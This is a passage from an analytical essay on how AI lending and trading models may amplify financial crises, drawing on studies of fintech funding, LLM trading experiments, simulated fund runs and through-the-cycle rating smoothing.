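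They concluded that the best explanation for the evidence was that lenders had lost the money to make new loans. Unlike banks, fintech lenders usually have no deposits, so they borrow from banks or sell their loans to investors. Both sources of funding became scarce in March 2020. A lender without funds must refuse every business, whether its PD is 1% or 10%. If risk models had been the main cause, more lenders would probably have stayed on the platform and concentrated on the safest applicants.

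Funding and models are not wholly separate, since investors may withdraw when their own estimates of risk go up. But funding problems and model problems need different remedies. Slower retraining by lenders would have done little in March 2020, while central bank support for the market in their loans could have kept some of them lending. Anyone studying past crises through total lending alone could also easily mistake a funding crisis for a model failure.

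Lenders with secure funding can instead lend more freely in a downturn. In *Shadow Banking in a Crisis*, Bao and Huang (2021) compared fintech and bank loans in China before and after the start of the pandemic. Fintech companies became more likely to lend to new and financially constrained borrowers, but the delinquency rate on their loans tripled, while the rate on bank loans showed no significant change. Borrowers who had both kinds of loan prioritized repaying the bank. A model retrained on this data would probably predict higher risk for fintech loans, which would make fintech companies more cautious about lending in the next downturn.

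### Data in place of collateral

AI lending might weaken an older source of procyclicality, which is that banks often lend against property. A shop owner with a house worth $500,000 might borrow up to 70% of its value, or $350,000. If house prices fall by 20%, the limit drops to $280,000, although the shop may be selling as much as before. Less credit means less spending and fewer house purchases, which push prices down further. A lender that uses AI to judge the shop by its sales has no need to cut credit when the house loses value.

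In *Data vs Collateral*, Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied more than 2 million Chinese firms that had borrowed from both ordinary banks and Ant Group, a large technology company. Once they accounted for demand, Ant's lending was not correlated with local house prices or business conditions. Bank lending responded significantly to house prices, whether or not the loan was secured on property.

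Ant's credit responded strongly to each firm's own circumstances, including its transaction volume and a score for its position in its network of customers and suppliers. This makes the earlier result less reassuring, because firms' circumstances can worsen together. In calm times, some shops' sales fall while others' rise, so the lender's reactions roughly cancel out across the economy. In a national recession, most shops sell less in the same month, so lending based on transactions could contract everywhere at once. It could perhaps also contract faster than lending based on property, because payment data arrive daily and house prices take months to adjust.

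The study can't show whether this would happen, because its data come from years in which China had no national recession. The lack of correlation with local conditions shows that Ant's lending did not follow regional ups and downs beyond what appeared in firms' own records, but it doesn't show how lending would respond to a shock that changed millions of those records at once.

An earlier paper, *How Do Machine Learning and Non-traditional Data Affect Credit Scoring?* (Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues, 2019), offers limited evidence on lending under stress. It examines loans that a Chinese fintech company made between May and September 2017. That November, China's central bank issued draft rules to tighten lending outside the banking system, and the supply of credit shrank. After this shock, models that combined machine learning with non-traditional data predicted losses and defaults better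 than conventional models did. Their advantage was smaller for borrowers with long credit histories.

Better predictions should help lenders reject fewer sound borrowers by mistake. But after credit contracts, some borrowers default because they can't refinance, and a model that correctly predicts those defaults will steer lenders away from the people who most need a new loan.

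## Herding by AI systems in markets and runs

Funds and traders can complete the feedback loop much faster than lenders, because selling shares moves their price at once and other funds' models take in the new price within seconds. People often call the result "herding", but they use the word for several kinds of joint selling with different causes. Most research on herding by AI systems uses models that stay fixed during the shock, so it is more relevant to shared reactions to the same inputs than to retraining.

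### Why funds sell together

If ten funds that own shares in the same bank all sold on the same morning, the trading records would look much the same under any of four explanations.

The funds may be herding in the strict sense. For example, one fund's analysts have good reason to think the bank is sound, but its manager sees the others selling, decides they must know something, and sells too. Hansen and Lee (2025) use the term the same way in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*.

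Funds can make the same trade without copying each other. If ten funds use similar models and read the same earnings report, each may decide to sell without knowing about the other nine.

A fund may be forced to sell shares it still thinks are cheap because it has lost money elsewhere and its lender wants repayment.

In a run, investors leave because they expect others to leave and know that those who stay will bear the losses. A manager who is confident that the bank is sound may still want to sell before the price collapses.

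The difference affects which remedies work. Hiding funds' trades from one another might reduce herding but would not reduce parallel action. Less borrowing would reduce forced selling even if every fund used the same model. Retraining is mainly a concern for parallel action and runs, where a new estimate can change what many investors choose to do.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several quantitative hedge funds suffered unprecedented losses. They owned shares that their models ranked highly and had sold borrowed shares that their models ranked poorly, so that gains and losses from general market moves would roughly cancel out. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, tried to reconstruct the episode from hedge-fund returns and a simulation of one such strategy.

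Khandani and Lo concluded that one or more large portfolios of this kind probably unwound first, and so quickly that the owner probably had no choice. The owner might have been a fund with several strategies, or a bank's own trading desk, facing a margin call (a lender's demand for more collateral). Selling the favoured shares and buying back the others moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Khandani and Lo quote Goldman Sachs's finance chief, who spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

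Borrowing explains how a small price move could spread so far. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, owns $400 million of shares and has sold another $400 million short, for total positions of eight times its capital. Another fund's liquidation pushes the shares it owns down by 2% and the shares it has shorted up by 2%. The fund loses $16 million, leaving $84 million. To get back to eight times its capital, it must cut its positions by 16%, from $800 million to $672 million. Its trades push prices further in the same direction for the next fund.

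In a follow-up study, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transactions data to date the selling more closely. Their simulations suggested a 45-minute burst on the morning of 1 August and a longer one from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. From 8 August, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew some of their capital, leaving less to counter the price movement when funds most needed it.

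The account is an inference from simulated strategies and does not identify the first seller. But it requires only similar holdings and borrowed money, not machine learning, retraining or copying.

A forced sale can happen without similar models if one fund is large and indebted enough. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes the forced sale by Situational Awareness, a hedge fund whose human managers had bet heavily on companies that supply the AI industry. The fund reportedly managed about $45 billion at its peak in early July 2026, with positions of up to four times its capital in listed shares. When those shares fell sharply, it faced margin calls and sold its whole listed portfolio at a discount to Citadel, another investment firm. If Citadel had also needed to sell, the fund would have had to find many smaller buyers in a falling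 market.

### Whether language models copy other traders

Hansen and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System, tested herding in the strict sense. They repeated a laboratory experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, but replaced the professionals with language models.

In the game, a share is worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds. Each trader privately receives a signal that is right 70% of the time. Taken alone, a good signal means the share is worth 70 on average, and a bad signal means 30. Traders act one at a time, and everyone can see whether earlier traders bought or sold.

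Copying other traders can be sensible in this game. If the price stays at 50 and the first two traders buy, the third can infer that both had good signals. If the third trader's own signal is bad, it cancels one of the good ones, so the share is still worth 70 on average and the trader should buy. Every later trader follows the same reasoning and buys, whatever their own signal. Private information then stops affecting what anyone does, which economists call an information cascade.

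The cascade doesn't start if the price fully reflects each trade. After two purchases, the price would be about 84, so a third trader with a bad signal, who values the share at 70, should sell. Copying the earlier traders earns nothing because the price already reflects what they knew.

Copying becomes profitable again if the price adjusts too slowly. In another version of the game, the market maker (the dealer who sets the price) believes there is only a 15% chance that anyone has real information. Two purchases then raise the price only to about 58, while an informed trader with a bad signal would value the share at about 69 and so would still expect to profit by copying the earlier buyers.

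Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro. Each model in turn played all 32 traders, in four sessions of eight. In every round, each trader stated what it would do after a good signal and after a bad one.

| Behaviour | People, full price adjustment | AI, full price adjustment | People, slow price adjustment | AI, slow price adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed its own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
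| Followed one signal, made no trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Made no trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Traded against its signal | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The AI agents never herded in either version. In the 9% of decisions where they made the same trade regardless of their signal, they traded against the crowd.

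Their explanations suggest that neglect of earlier trades, rather than good judgement, kept the agents from following the crowd. In nearly two-thirds of cases, they valued the share at 70 or 30 based on their own signal alone. In one session, a run of sales had driven the price down to 15.52. Those sales were strong evidence that the share was worthless, but two agents overlooked this and said they would buy even after a bad signal, because 30 was more than 15.52. When the price adjusted slowly, following the crowd would have been more profitable in about 37% of decisions, but the agents did not do so in any of them.

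Hansen and Lee induced herding by adding guidance on how to maximise profit. In each round where theory favoured copying, they told the agents in the prompt that it was best to "follow the herd". When prices adjusted slowly, the agents herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the experiment's currency. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 herded in 75% of decisions, while Nova Pro never did.

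Hansen and Lee told agents to act as a professional trader or a perfectly rational investor, but this general instruction to maximise profit barely changed the results. The herding therefore came from telling the agents exactly when to copy, which no real firm could know. A firm that trained its agents on past profits might teach them something similar, but the experiment didn't test this.

Once agents began to follow one another, copying was also the better choice more often, in 82% of decisions instead of 37%. This is probably because each copied trade makes the record more one-sided and gives the next trader a stronger apparent reason to copy.

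The agents received the record of trades and their own earlier reasoning as inputs, but the parameters of all four models stayed fixed.

Each trader in this experiment received an independent signal, so the low rate of herding is reassuring only if traders have different information. Traders who all relied on one news service could make the same mistake, like the lenders that misread the storm. Each would still be following its own signal, so a test for herding would find none.

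In a variation on the experiment, Hansen and Lee changed the colours of the signals so that red meant good news and green bad news, the reverse of the usual association. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then traded the wrong way in every decision, even though the instructions explained the colours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the more advanced model, behaved much as before. In a market of traders built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of them would have made the same wrong trades without copying one another. Hansen and Lee compare this to shocks in which a familiar signal no longer has its usual meaning.

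### Algorithms that learn to run

The closest experimental equivalent to retraining on a shock is in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues. The paper tests two kinds of AI investor in a simulated mutual fund, one that learns from its own results and one that reasons from a written description.

The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can choose whether to redeem their shares early or stay. An investor who redeems gets 1. For those who stay, the fund pays 2 with probability θ, and otherwise defaults and pays nothing. To pay out $1 early, the fund must sell assets worth $1.25, so each departure leaves less for the investors who remain. If W of them leave, a successful fund pays each of the others

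2 × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

If θ is below 0.5, leaving is better even if everyone else stays, because the expected payment is less than 1. If θ is above about 0.76, staying is better even if the other 29 all leave. Between those levels, the best choice depends on what the others do, so a run can be self-fulfilling.

The learning investors use Q-learning, a simple method of trial and error. For each level of θ, an investor keeps one estimate of what it earns by redeeming and another of what it earns by staying. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate, then updates that estimate:

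new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest payment

The learning rate, α, works like the weight on new data, w, in the minimal loop. Anand and colleagues set it at 0.1. The investors also experiment by choosing at random, often at first and gradually less over 500,000 rounds.

When the fund could not default and paid 2θ, scaled down for early redemptions, all the investors redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was above. Adding the risk of default left the average payment the same, so it should have made no difference, but many investors kept redeeming until θ was about 0.85, well into the range where staying is better whatever anyone else does.

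When θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, the average payment is 1.6, and most investors at first learn to stay. But each default reduces an investor's estimate of what staying pays by a tenth. Five defaults in a row lower it from 1.6 to 0.94, which is less than the certain payment of 1 from redeeming. With a 20% chance of default, such a streak occurs on average about once every 3,900 rounds. The investor then redeems and, apart from occasional experiments, no longer collects the data that would correct its estimate, so the estimate remains too low.

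Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Investors strengthen the effect when they leave, because the fund then pays less to those who remain, and fewer defaults are enough to drive out the next investor.

Anand and colleagues found that making defaults less severe, while keeping the average payment the same, greatly reduced runs. When a defaulting fund paid 0.75 instead of nothing, learners switched from redeeming to staying at a θ about 0.2 lower. Slower learning also helped. At a θ of 0.8, fast learners turned to redeeming early, slower ones turned later, and the slowest were still staying when the simulation ended. The researchers regard this as a delay, since defaults continue to erode the estimated payoff from staying. For a real fund, a long enough delay might be nearly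 as useful as preventing the run.

This simulation includes most of the steps in the argument about retraining. The investors all use the same algorithm and update on recent outcomes, and a default affects everyone who stayed invested, all in the same round. Their response reduces what the others earn, which worsens the data for the next update. Nobody buys the assets at a better price, and the 20 passive investors never react. In the other experiments with AI traders in this section, and in the one by Ross and colleagues, bad outcomes do not change the models themselves.

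The match is incomplete, which affects how far the result applies. Redemptions reduce payments but don't make default more likely, because θ is fixed in advance. Much of the damage comes from missing data, and a single cautious learner could have the same problem. The result is therefore more relevant to lending than to share trading, because a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, while a fund that has sold a share can still look up its price. Banks also fit their models to years of records on many borrowers, and a rule that puts a weight of 0.1 on each new result is a poor representation of that.

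### Language models in the same fund

The second kind of investor was a language model, DeepSeek's R1. Anand and colleagues gave thirty separate copies the same description of the fund and asked each to redeem or stay. The model stayed fixed and had no earlier rounds to learn from, so it could not learn to avoid default risk. It calculated the average payment from the description, and adding default risk made almost no difference to its choices.

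The copies agreed with one another and with theory when θ was clearly low or clearly high. They split in the middle range, even though they had identical instructions and the model was on its least random setting. At a θ of 0.55, some copies stayed because they predicted that the others would cooperate and stay. Other copies redeemed because they predicted that the rest would play safe, treated each as equally likely to redeem or stay, or chose the option that avoided the worst possible result.

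Investors who share a model do not necessarily act alike, because small numerical differences between runs can lead copies of the model to different answers when several are defensible. But these differences arise only in close cases, so they give little protection against herding when the news is clearly bad.

Anand and colleagues also found that fewer copies of the model redeemed when the description didn't mention funds or money. They suspect the financial language triggered caution the model had learned in training. If so, a change in how firms word their instructions could shift many investors' choices at once, even without new information about the fund.

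The copies became more consistent when each received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ instead of the exact figure. All thirty then reasoned that the others would redeem if their readings fell below some cut-off, and followed the same kind of rule themselves. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a short summary of the research, presents such private signals as a possible remedy for the models' unpredictability.

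The signals made the copies' reasoning more alike than their actions. At a θ of 0.55, with readings up to 0.05 too high or too low, 16 copies redeemed and 14 stayed because they applied similar rules to different readings. With much more accurate readings, nearly all the investors switched together as θ crossed the cut-off. This made their behaviour easier to predict, but it also meant that more of them redeemed when a run occurred.

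### How speed affects a run

Danielsson and Uthemann use the same branch of game theory to argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe. In their account, an institution facing a shock must basically decide whether to run or stay. AI systems can analyse the situation and act sooner than people can, so a crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours.

In the model, θ is the strength of the financial system, measured as the share of traders who can run without causing a crisis. A trader who stays always pays c but receives b only if there is no crisis. Running costs and brings nothing. Each trader has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ and runs if that estimate is low enough.

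At the tipping point, a trader is undecided between staying and running. Under the standard assumptions of these models, that trader regards every number of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. The trader therefore puts the system's chance of survival at θ and the expected gain from staying at bθ − c, which is zero when θ equals c/b. If c is half of b, a system that cannot withstand the departure of half its traders will collapse.

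Danielsson and Uthemann add speed by assuming that AI traders always get out when they try, while people succeed only with probability p. If a share μ of traders are AI systems, the tipping point becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Suppose c/b is 0.5 and human traders get out 60% of the time. With only human traders, the tipping point is 0.30. If half the traders are AI systems, it rises to 0.40. A system that can withstand the departure of 35% of traders is therefore safe in the first case but collapses in the second. The tipping point rises because fast exits do more damage to those who stay, which gives everyone more reason to leave early.

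A faster trading app that raised people's chance of getting out would have the same effect, because nothing in the equation is specific to AI. The assumption that every AI trader gets out, however many try at once, is also doubtful in a market with few buyers. Speed helps a seller mostly by putting it ahead of others, so the advantage shrinks when all sellers are fast.

As private estimates in the model become more accurate, the tipping point does not move, but almost all traders stay when the system is stronger than that point and almost all run when it is weaker. If traders rely mainly on shared public information, a system of the same strength can either stay calm or suffer a run. A false report that many AI systems read could then be enough to start a run in a system that would otherwise have survived.

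The model sets traders' rules, speed and accuracy before the shock and never changes them, so retraining plays no part in the result. The model also does not measure time in real units, so the claim about minutes and hours rests on what is known about automated trading, not on the equations.

### Whether rational traders steady prices

Hansen and Lee draw a more hopeful conclusion from their experiment. If investors follow advice from AI that relies on its own information, they should be less prone to the copying that inflates bubbles. Prices would then stay closer to what assets are worth and have less far to fall.

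*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) provides some support. The study used a market well known for producing bubbles among human traders, even though everyone can work out what the share is worth. The share pays an average dividend of 0.7 per period, cash earns 5%, and the organisers buy the share back for 14 at the end, so it is worth 14 throughout. In markets of twenty identical AI traders, the typical gap between price and value was less than 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The gap was about 21 for the average price across nineteen human markets.

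The other four models did less well. Prices in the GPT-3.5, Grok-2 and Mistral Large markets formed something like a human bubble, but much smaller, and those in the Gemini 1.5 Pro market fell well below 14 before recovering. When all six models traded together, prices stayed near 14 in two markets but formed a noticeable bubble in the third, so mixing models did not reliably prevent bubbles. All six models are old, and newer ones may trade more sensibly.

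The agents could adjust their trading by writing notes to themselves for later rounds, but their models stayed fixed. Because the share's value never changed and no trader had borrowed money, the market had no shock for the agents to learn from, no forced sellers and no reason for a run.

Running can be the rational choice, so the evidence on bubbles doesn't refute the argument about runs. A trader who understands the situation perfectly will still leave if enough others are about to leave. Better reasoning stops traders from copying people who know nothing, but whoever leaves last still loses money. It could still help indirectly, since funds that haven't bought into a bubble have less to lose when prices fall.

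Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to absorb small disturbances and reduce day-to-day volatility, but to make rare crises worse. If they are right, years of calm markets would be weak evidence that AI had made the financial system safer.

### Looking for the effect across a whole market

Aldridge and Krawciw simulated two AI-run portfolios and found that the chance of both losing money in the same period rose from 39.2% in calm conditions to 79.3% under stress. They attribute the increase to the portfolios' dependence on a shared public signal, such as a common news feed.

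The two percentages are inputs to the simulation. Aldridge and Krawciw chose them as targets and solved for the settings that would produce them. Each portfolio's return is

μ + βF + √(1 − β²) × ε

where μ is the average return, F is the shared signal, ε is chance specific to that portfolio, and β sets how much the signal matters. The correlation between the two returns is β². To hit the targets, it has to rise from 0.21 in calm conditions to 0.81 under stress. The simulation involves no AI system, no trading and no market data, and nothing in it learns.

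Most of the 40-point increase comes from the assumption that every portfolio does worse under stress, not from the higher correlation. Aldridge and Krawciw assumed that each portfolio loses money 60% of the time in calm conditions and 85% under stress. Two unrelated portfolios with those odds would both lose money 36% of the time in calm conditions and 72% under stress. That accounts for about 36 points of the increase, leaving only about 4 from the higher correlation.

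A pair of portfolios is a poor test of crowding because two portfolios often lose at the same time by chance. With twenty portfolios and the same stress settings, the chance that all of them lose at once would be about 60%, compared with about 4% if they were unrelated. Correlation can therefore matter a great deal in a market with many funds, but the simulation provides no evidence that AI raises correlation to 0.81.

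In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Herding and Systemic Fragility in Financial Markets*, Sabkha and Jbir studied the daily share returns of major US financial firms from 2010 to 2025. They measured exposure to AI by analysing the text of the firms' annual reports, and herding by the dispersion of returns, or how widely the firms' returns differed on a given day.

The dispersion measure assumes that a big market move normally spreads returns out. Suppose one bank's shares usually move half as much as the market and another's move one and a half times as much. If the market falls 1%, they should fall 0.5% and 1.5%, a gap of 1 point. If it falls 4%, they should fall 2% and 6%, a gap of 4 points. If the gap is only 2 points when the market falls 4%, investors seem to be selling both banks' shares with less regard to their differences, and researchers who use this method count that as herding.

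Sabkha and Jbir found that AI adoption did not increase herding on average. In downturns, however, herding was stronger when AI exposure across the sector was higher, particularly after 2017. One would expect this pattern if similar systems behaved differently from one another in ordinary times but converged under stress.

Both measures are indirect. The share prices reflect the decisions of people and funds that trade bank shares, while the annual reports describe AI use at the banks. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud could raise the index even if no AI system traded. Low dispersion can also result from parallel action or forced selling rather than herding in the strict sense. In March 2020, for instance, investors had good reason to sell shares in most banks at once.

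AI exposure across the sector has tended to rise over the years, but so have many other things, including the use of index funds, which buy and sell every share in a group together. A link that strengthens after 2017 could reflect any of these trends. Share prices and annual reports also don't show whether a firm's models were retrained during a downturn or stayed fixed, so the result could come from fixed models responding similarly to new inputs or from models being retrained in similar ways.

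Higher AI adoption across the sector was also associated with lower systemic stress in ordinary conditions. This and the stronger herding in downturns fit Danielsson and Uthemann's prediction of calmer markets with worse crises. The lower stress could also have a simpler explanation, which is that financial firms adopted AI during the long recovery from the 2008 crisis, when stress was falling for other reasons.

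## Through-the-cycle smoothing and its costs

The simplest way to keep lenders' estimates from swinging in a shock is to give recent losses little weight. This is called rating through the cycle, and rating agencies and banks were doing it long before they had machine learning. Their records provide good evidence of the drawbacks of stable estimates.

### How to look through a cycle

A bank can estimate its default rate from a long average. In the earlier example, 1% of borrowers default in an ordinary year and 4% in a recession year. When a recession year replaces an ordinary one, a twenty-year average rises by only 0.15 percentage points, while a five-year average rises by 0.6 points. Both averages fall again when the recession year drops out of the window, although nothing has happened to borrowers then.

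An analyst can instead grade borrowers by how they would fare in a fixed bad scenario. *Procyclicality in Basel II* (Gordy and Howells, 2004) cites evidence that rating agencies do something like this. Suppose a water company and a hotel chain each have a 1% chance of default this year, but a severe recession would raise the water company's to 1.5% and the hotel chain's to 8%. The analyst gives the hotel chain a lower grade even in a boom. Because the analyst has already assumed a severe recession, the grade stays the same when one comes, unless the hotel chain turns out weaker than expected or the recession is worse than the scenario.

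Agencies also try to separate lasting changes in a firm's credit quality from temporary ones. The economist Gunter Löffler modelled this in 2004 with a Kalman filter, a statistical method that revises an estimate each time a new observation arrives. The filter makes smaller revisions when more of the movement in the data is temporary. Agencies have to make this distinction while events are still unfolding, which is difficult because the first year of a long decline can look just like a recession.

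### The price of stable ratings

Altman and Rijken measured the benefits and drawbacks of this practice in *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability* (2005). They compared S&P's ratings from 1981 to 2001 with credit scores based on six facts about each company, such as the market value of its shares relative to its debts. They converted the scores to S&P's scale without smoothing, then looked for the smoothing rule that best reproduced how the real ratings moved.

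In the best-fitting rule, the agency changes a rating only when the firm's lasting credit quality has moved 1.8 notches away from it, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A−. The agency then makes only 70% of the required change for a downgrade and 60% for an upgrade.

For example, if a firm's credit quality falls by 1.5 notches, its rating doesn't change. If it falls by 2.5 notches, the agency cuts the rating by about 1.75, which leaves the firm 0.75 notches weaker than its new rating implies. A further fall of just over one notch would trigger another downgrade, but an upgrade would take an improvement of more than 2.5 notches. One downgrade therefore makes another more likely. In the real data, ratings drifted down by about another 0.3 notches in the two years after a downgrade.

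The table gives Altman and Rijken's estimates of how S&P's ratings differed from scores designed to predict default within a year.

| Measure | Ignoring temporary changes | Threshold and partial adjustment | Agency's better information | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rating change in a quarter | Divided by 1.5 | Divided by 5.0 | None | Divided by 7.4 |
| Delay to downgrades (years) | 0.32 | 0.42 | −0.18 | 0.56 |
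| Delay to upgrades (years) | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy one year ahead (points) | −4 | −4 | +2 | −6 |
| Accuracy six years ahead (points) | −0.5 | −2 | +3.5 | +1 |

Accuracy here means the accuracy ratio, which is 0% if ratings rank firms at random and 100% if they rank every firm that defaults below every firm that survives. Over one year, smoothing lowered the ratio by 8 points, and the agency's more detailed knowledge of firms recovered only 2 of them. Over six years, smoothing lowered it much less, and the agency's ratings were slightly more accurate overall, though by less than the margin of error. A lender whose loans last a year therefore loses much more accuracy by using stable ratings than one whose loans last six.

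Most of the stability came from the threshold and partial adjustment, not from any skill at separating lasting changes from temporary ones. But the agency was right to ignore some changes, because the one-year scores fell too far around a typical downgrade and reversed about 15% of the net fall over the following two years.

The size of the gain in stability is less certain than the table suggests. In another article from the same year, *The Impact of the Rating Agencies' Through-the-cycle Methodology on Rating Dynamics*, Altman and Rijken estimate that rating changes fall overall by a factor of 3.5, not 7.4, and that both practices contribute equally. All these numbers also come from companies large enough to have a public rating, so they may not apply to credit cards or small-business loans.

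A through-the-cycle rating is also harder to use on its own. *A Markov approach to credit rating migration conditional on economic states* (Kalkbrener and Packham, 2024) models a firm's rating and the state of the economy together, so that what happens next depends only on their current values. The rating alone has this property only under restrictive conditions. Knowing whether the economy is in recession will therefore usually improve a prediction of a BBB-rated firm's future.

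Altman and Rijken found that combining the agency's ratings with a simple bankruptcy score was more accurate than using either alone. Over three years, the accuracy ratio was 73.0% for the ratings, 72.6% for the score and 75.9% for the combination. This favors keeping both a fast estimate and a slow one over replacing the fast one with the slow one.

### A lower peak and a longer tail

In the minimal loop, smoothing means choosing a low weight, w, on new data. Suppose a shock adds 2 percentage points to the default rate for one quarter, and the loop gain, g, is 0.5. The table shows how far lenders' PD estimates are above normal in selected quarters, and the sum of these gaps over all quarters.

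| Weight on new data | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 8 | Quarter 20 | Sum over all quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.8 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 4 |
| w = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 4 |

Slow updating cuts the peak gap by seven-eighths but leaves the sum of the gaps unchanged. The first gap is w·s, where s is the shock, and each later gap is the previous one multiplied by 1 − w(1 − g). The gaps therefore sum to w·s divided by w(1 − g). The w cancels, leaving s/(1 − g), which is 4. The defaults that lenders cause are g times the gap, so they total 2 points in both cases. The worst quarter accounts for 0.8 of those points with fast updating and 0.1 with slow updating.

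This result holds for any system that settles down after a shock and is linear, meaning that doubling the shock doubles the response. In such a system, lenders who update slowly spread the harm over a longer period without reducing it. That is an improvement only if a large, brief disturbance does more damage than a small, long one.

In finance it often does, because many rules and contracts have thresholds. Suppose a bank has enough spare capital to absorb a 1-point rise in its estimates. With fast updating, its estimates rise by 1.6 points and it has to stop lending, while with slow updating they never rise by more than 0.2 points and it keeps lending. Margin calls have a similar effect, since a fund that can't find the cash today has to sell today, even if prices will recover next month. In a run, investors who might tolerate years of slightly poor results leave immediately when losses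 look large. If harm rises with the square of the gap, total harm is 4.0 with fast updating and only about 0.4 with slow updating.

Small errors can also do damage if they last. After the same one-quarter shock, fast updaters' estimates stay more than 0.1 points too high for six quarters, and slow updaters' estimates do so for fourteen. After the four-quarter recession in the earlier example, slow updaters' estimates are still about 0.4 points above normal three years into the recovery. A business that narrowly misses their cut-off can't get a loan to rehire staff, even though defaults among similar firms are nearly back to normal.

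A long memory is more useful in a boom. Gordy and Howells describe research by Berger and Udell suggesting that loan officers gradually forget the lessons of the last wave of losses. Lenders relax their standards until large losses return, then tighten them drastically. A model that still gives weight to a recession eight years ago would slow the relaxation, so lenders would have less of it to reverse.

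### Where smoothing fails

Smoothing works on the assumption that bad conditions will pass. Suppose customers of high-street shops move online for good, and the shops' true PD rises from 2% to 8%. A lender that refuses anyone above 5% and updates with w = 0.8 stops lending to them after one quarter. With w = 0.1, it stops only in the seventh quarter, even without feedback. Until then, it makes loans on which it will probably lose money, and that money isn't available to firms with better prospects. Economists often cite Japan in the 1990s, where banks propped up failing firms with new loans and so may have held back healthier competitors.

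Slow estimates can also conceal losses. In the earlier example, a bank with a through-the-cycle PD of 1.5% would expect to lose $675 million a year on $100 billion of loans if it loses 45% of each loan that defaults. In a recession year, when 4% of borrowers default, it loses $1.8 billion. If the bank's investors see only the smooth estimate, they don't learn about the other $1.1 billion until borrowers default. Some may then stop trusting the bank's figures and leave, which can start a run.

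Thresholds cause another failure by making rating changes rarer but larger. Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher, in *Rating Through-the-Cycle*, found that through-the-cycle ratings are more stable at first but prone to "cliff effects", or sudden large downgrades, and are worse at predicting default. Grading firms against a harsher stress scenario only partly solved the problem, because agencies could still delay a change.

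Cliffs are especially troublesome after a common shock. Suppose the credit quality of 1,000 firms is spread evenly from 1.8 notches above their ratings to 1.8 below, and a recession lowers every firm's lasting quality by 0.9 notches. Under Altman and Rijken's rule, 750 firms keep their ratings. The other 250 cross the threshold at the same time, and the agency cuts their ratings by about 1.6 notches on average. The average rating across all 1,000 firms falls by only 0.4 notches, which understates how serious the shock is for the downgraded firms. If any of them fall below the lowest grade that pension funds may hold, the funds must all sell those firms' bonds at the same time.

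Banks can also exploit this discretion. A bank that is short of capital has a strong reason to describe its borrowers' troubles as temporary, and for a year or two nobody can prove it wrong.

### Smoothing the requirement and leaving the estimate alone

Gordy and Howells, economists at the US Federal Reserve, argued that banks should keep their risk estimates up to date and that regulators should smooth only the capital requirement calculated from them. They tested the idea by simulating twenty banks over 100 years. Each bank had 2,000 business loans, and its borrowers' fortunes depended on a national economic factor, a bank-specific factor, and chance.

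The through-the-cycle version sorted all borrowers in the economy from safest to riskiest, put a fixed share in each grade and gave every grade its long-run average probability of default. Capital requirements then varied by less than 2 percentage points, compared with 6 points when banks used point-in-time estimates. But changes in the smoother requirement over time were almost unrelated to changes in risk. An investor could still tell which of two banks was riskier in a given year, but not whether either had become riskier since the year before.

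The simulation probably makes through-the-cycle ratings look worse than they are. It fixed the share of borrowers in each grade, so a recession that weakened every firm equally left all grades unchanged. Real agencies downgrade more firms than they upgrade in a recession, so their ratings retain some information about the cycle.

Gordy and Howells also considered a flatter capital formula, in which the requirement rises less steeply with risk. A modest change had little effect, while a large one would have made capital charges too high for safe loans and too low for risky ones, giving banks a reason to sell the safe ones. They preferred to smooth the final requirement and tested two ways to do it.

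Each year, the first rule moves each bank's requirement a quarter of the way from last year's level to the level that current risk implies. If last year's requirement was 6% and current risk implies 8%, this year's is 6.5%. Investors who know the rule can work backwards from 6% and 6.5% to the unsmoothed 8%, so they lose no information.

Under the other rule, the regulator announces a single multiplier for all banks, above 1 in good years and below 1 in bad ones. The requirement's standard deviation over time was 0.90 percentage points without smoothing, 0.53 with gradual adjustment, and 0.46 with the multiplier.

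The multiplier worked less well when banks' local economies differed more from the national one. In that case, the unsmoothed figure was 0.96, and gradual adjustment lowered it to 0.59, but the multiplier only to 0.73. A bank in a region that is booming while the country is in recession would get relief it doesn't need.

Gradual adjustment is easier for banks to exploit than a multiplier. Suppose a weak bank switches to much riskier loans, which raises its unsmoothed requirement from 6% to 10%. Under gradual adjustment, its actual requirement is 7% in the first year and 8.7% in the fourth, so for years it can take these risks with less capital than they justify. With a multiplier of 0.8, the requirement would jump from 4.8% to 8% at once. Gordy and Howells acknowledged this weakness of gradual adjustment, but noted that the multiplier requires a regulator to judge the state of the economy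 and defend that judgment to politicians.

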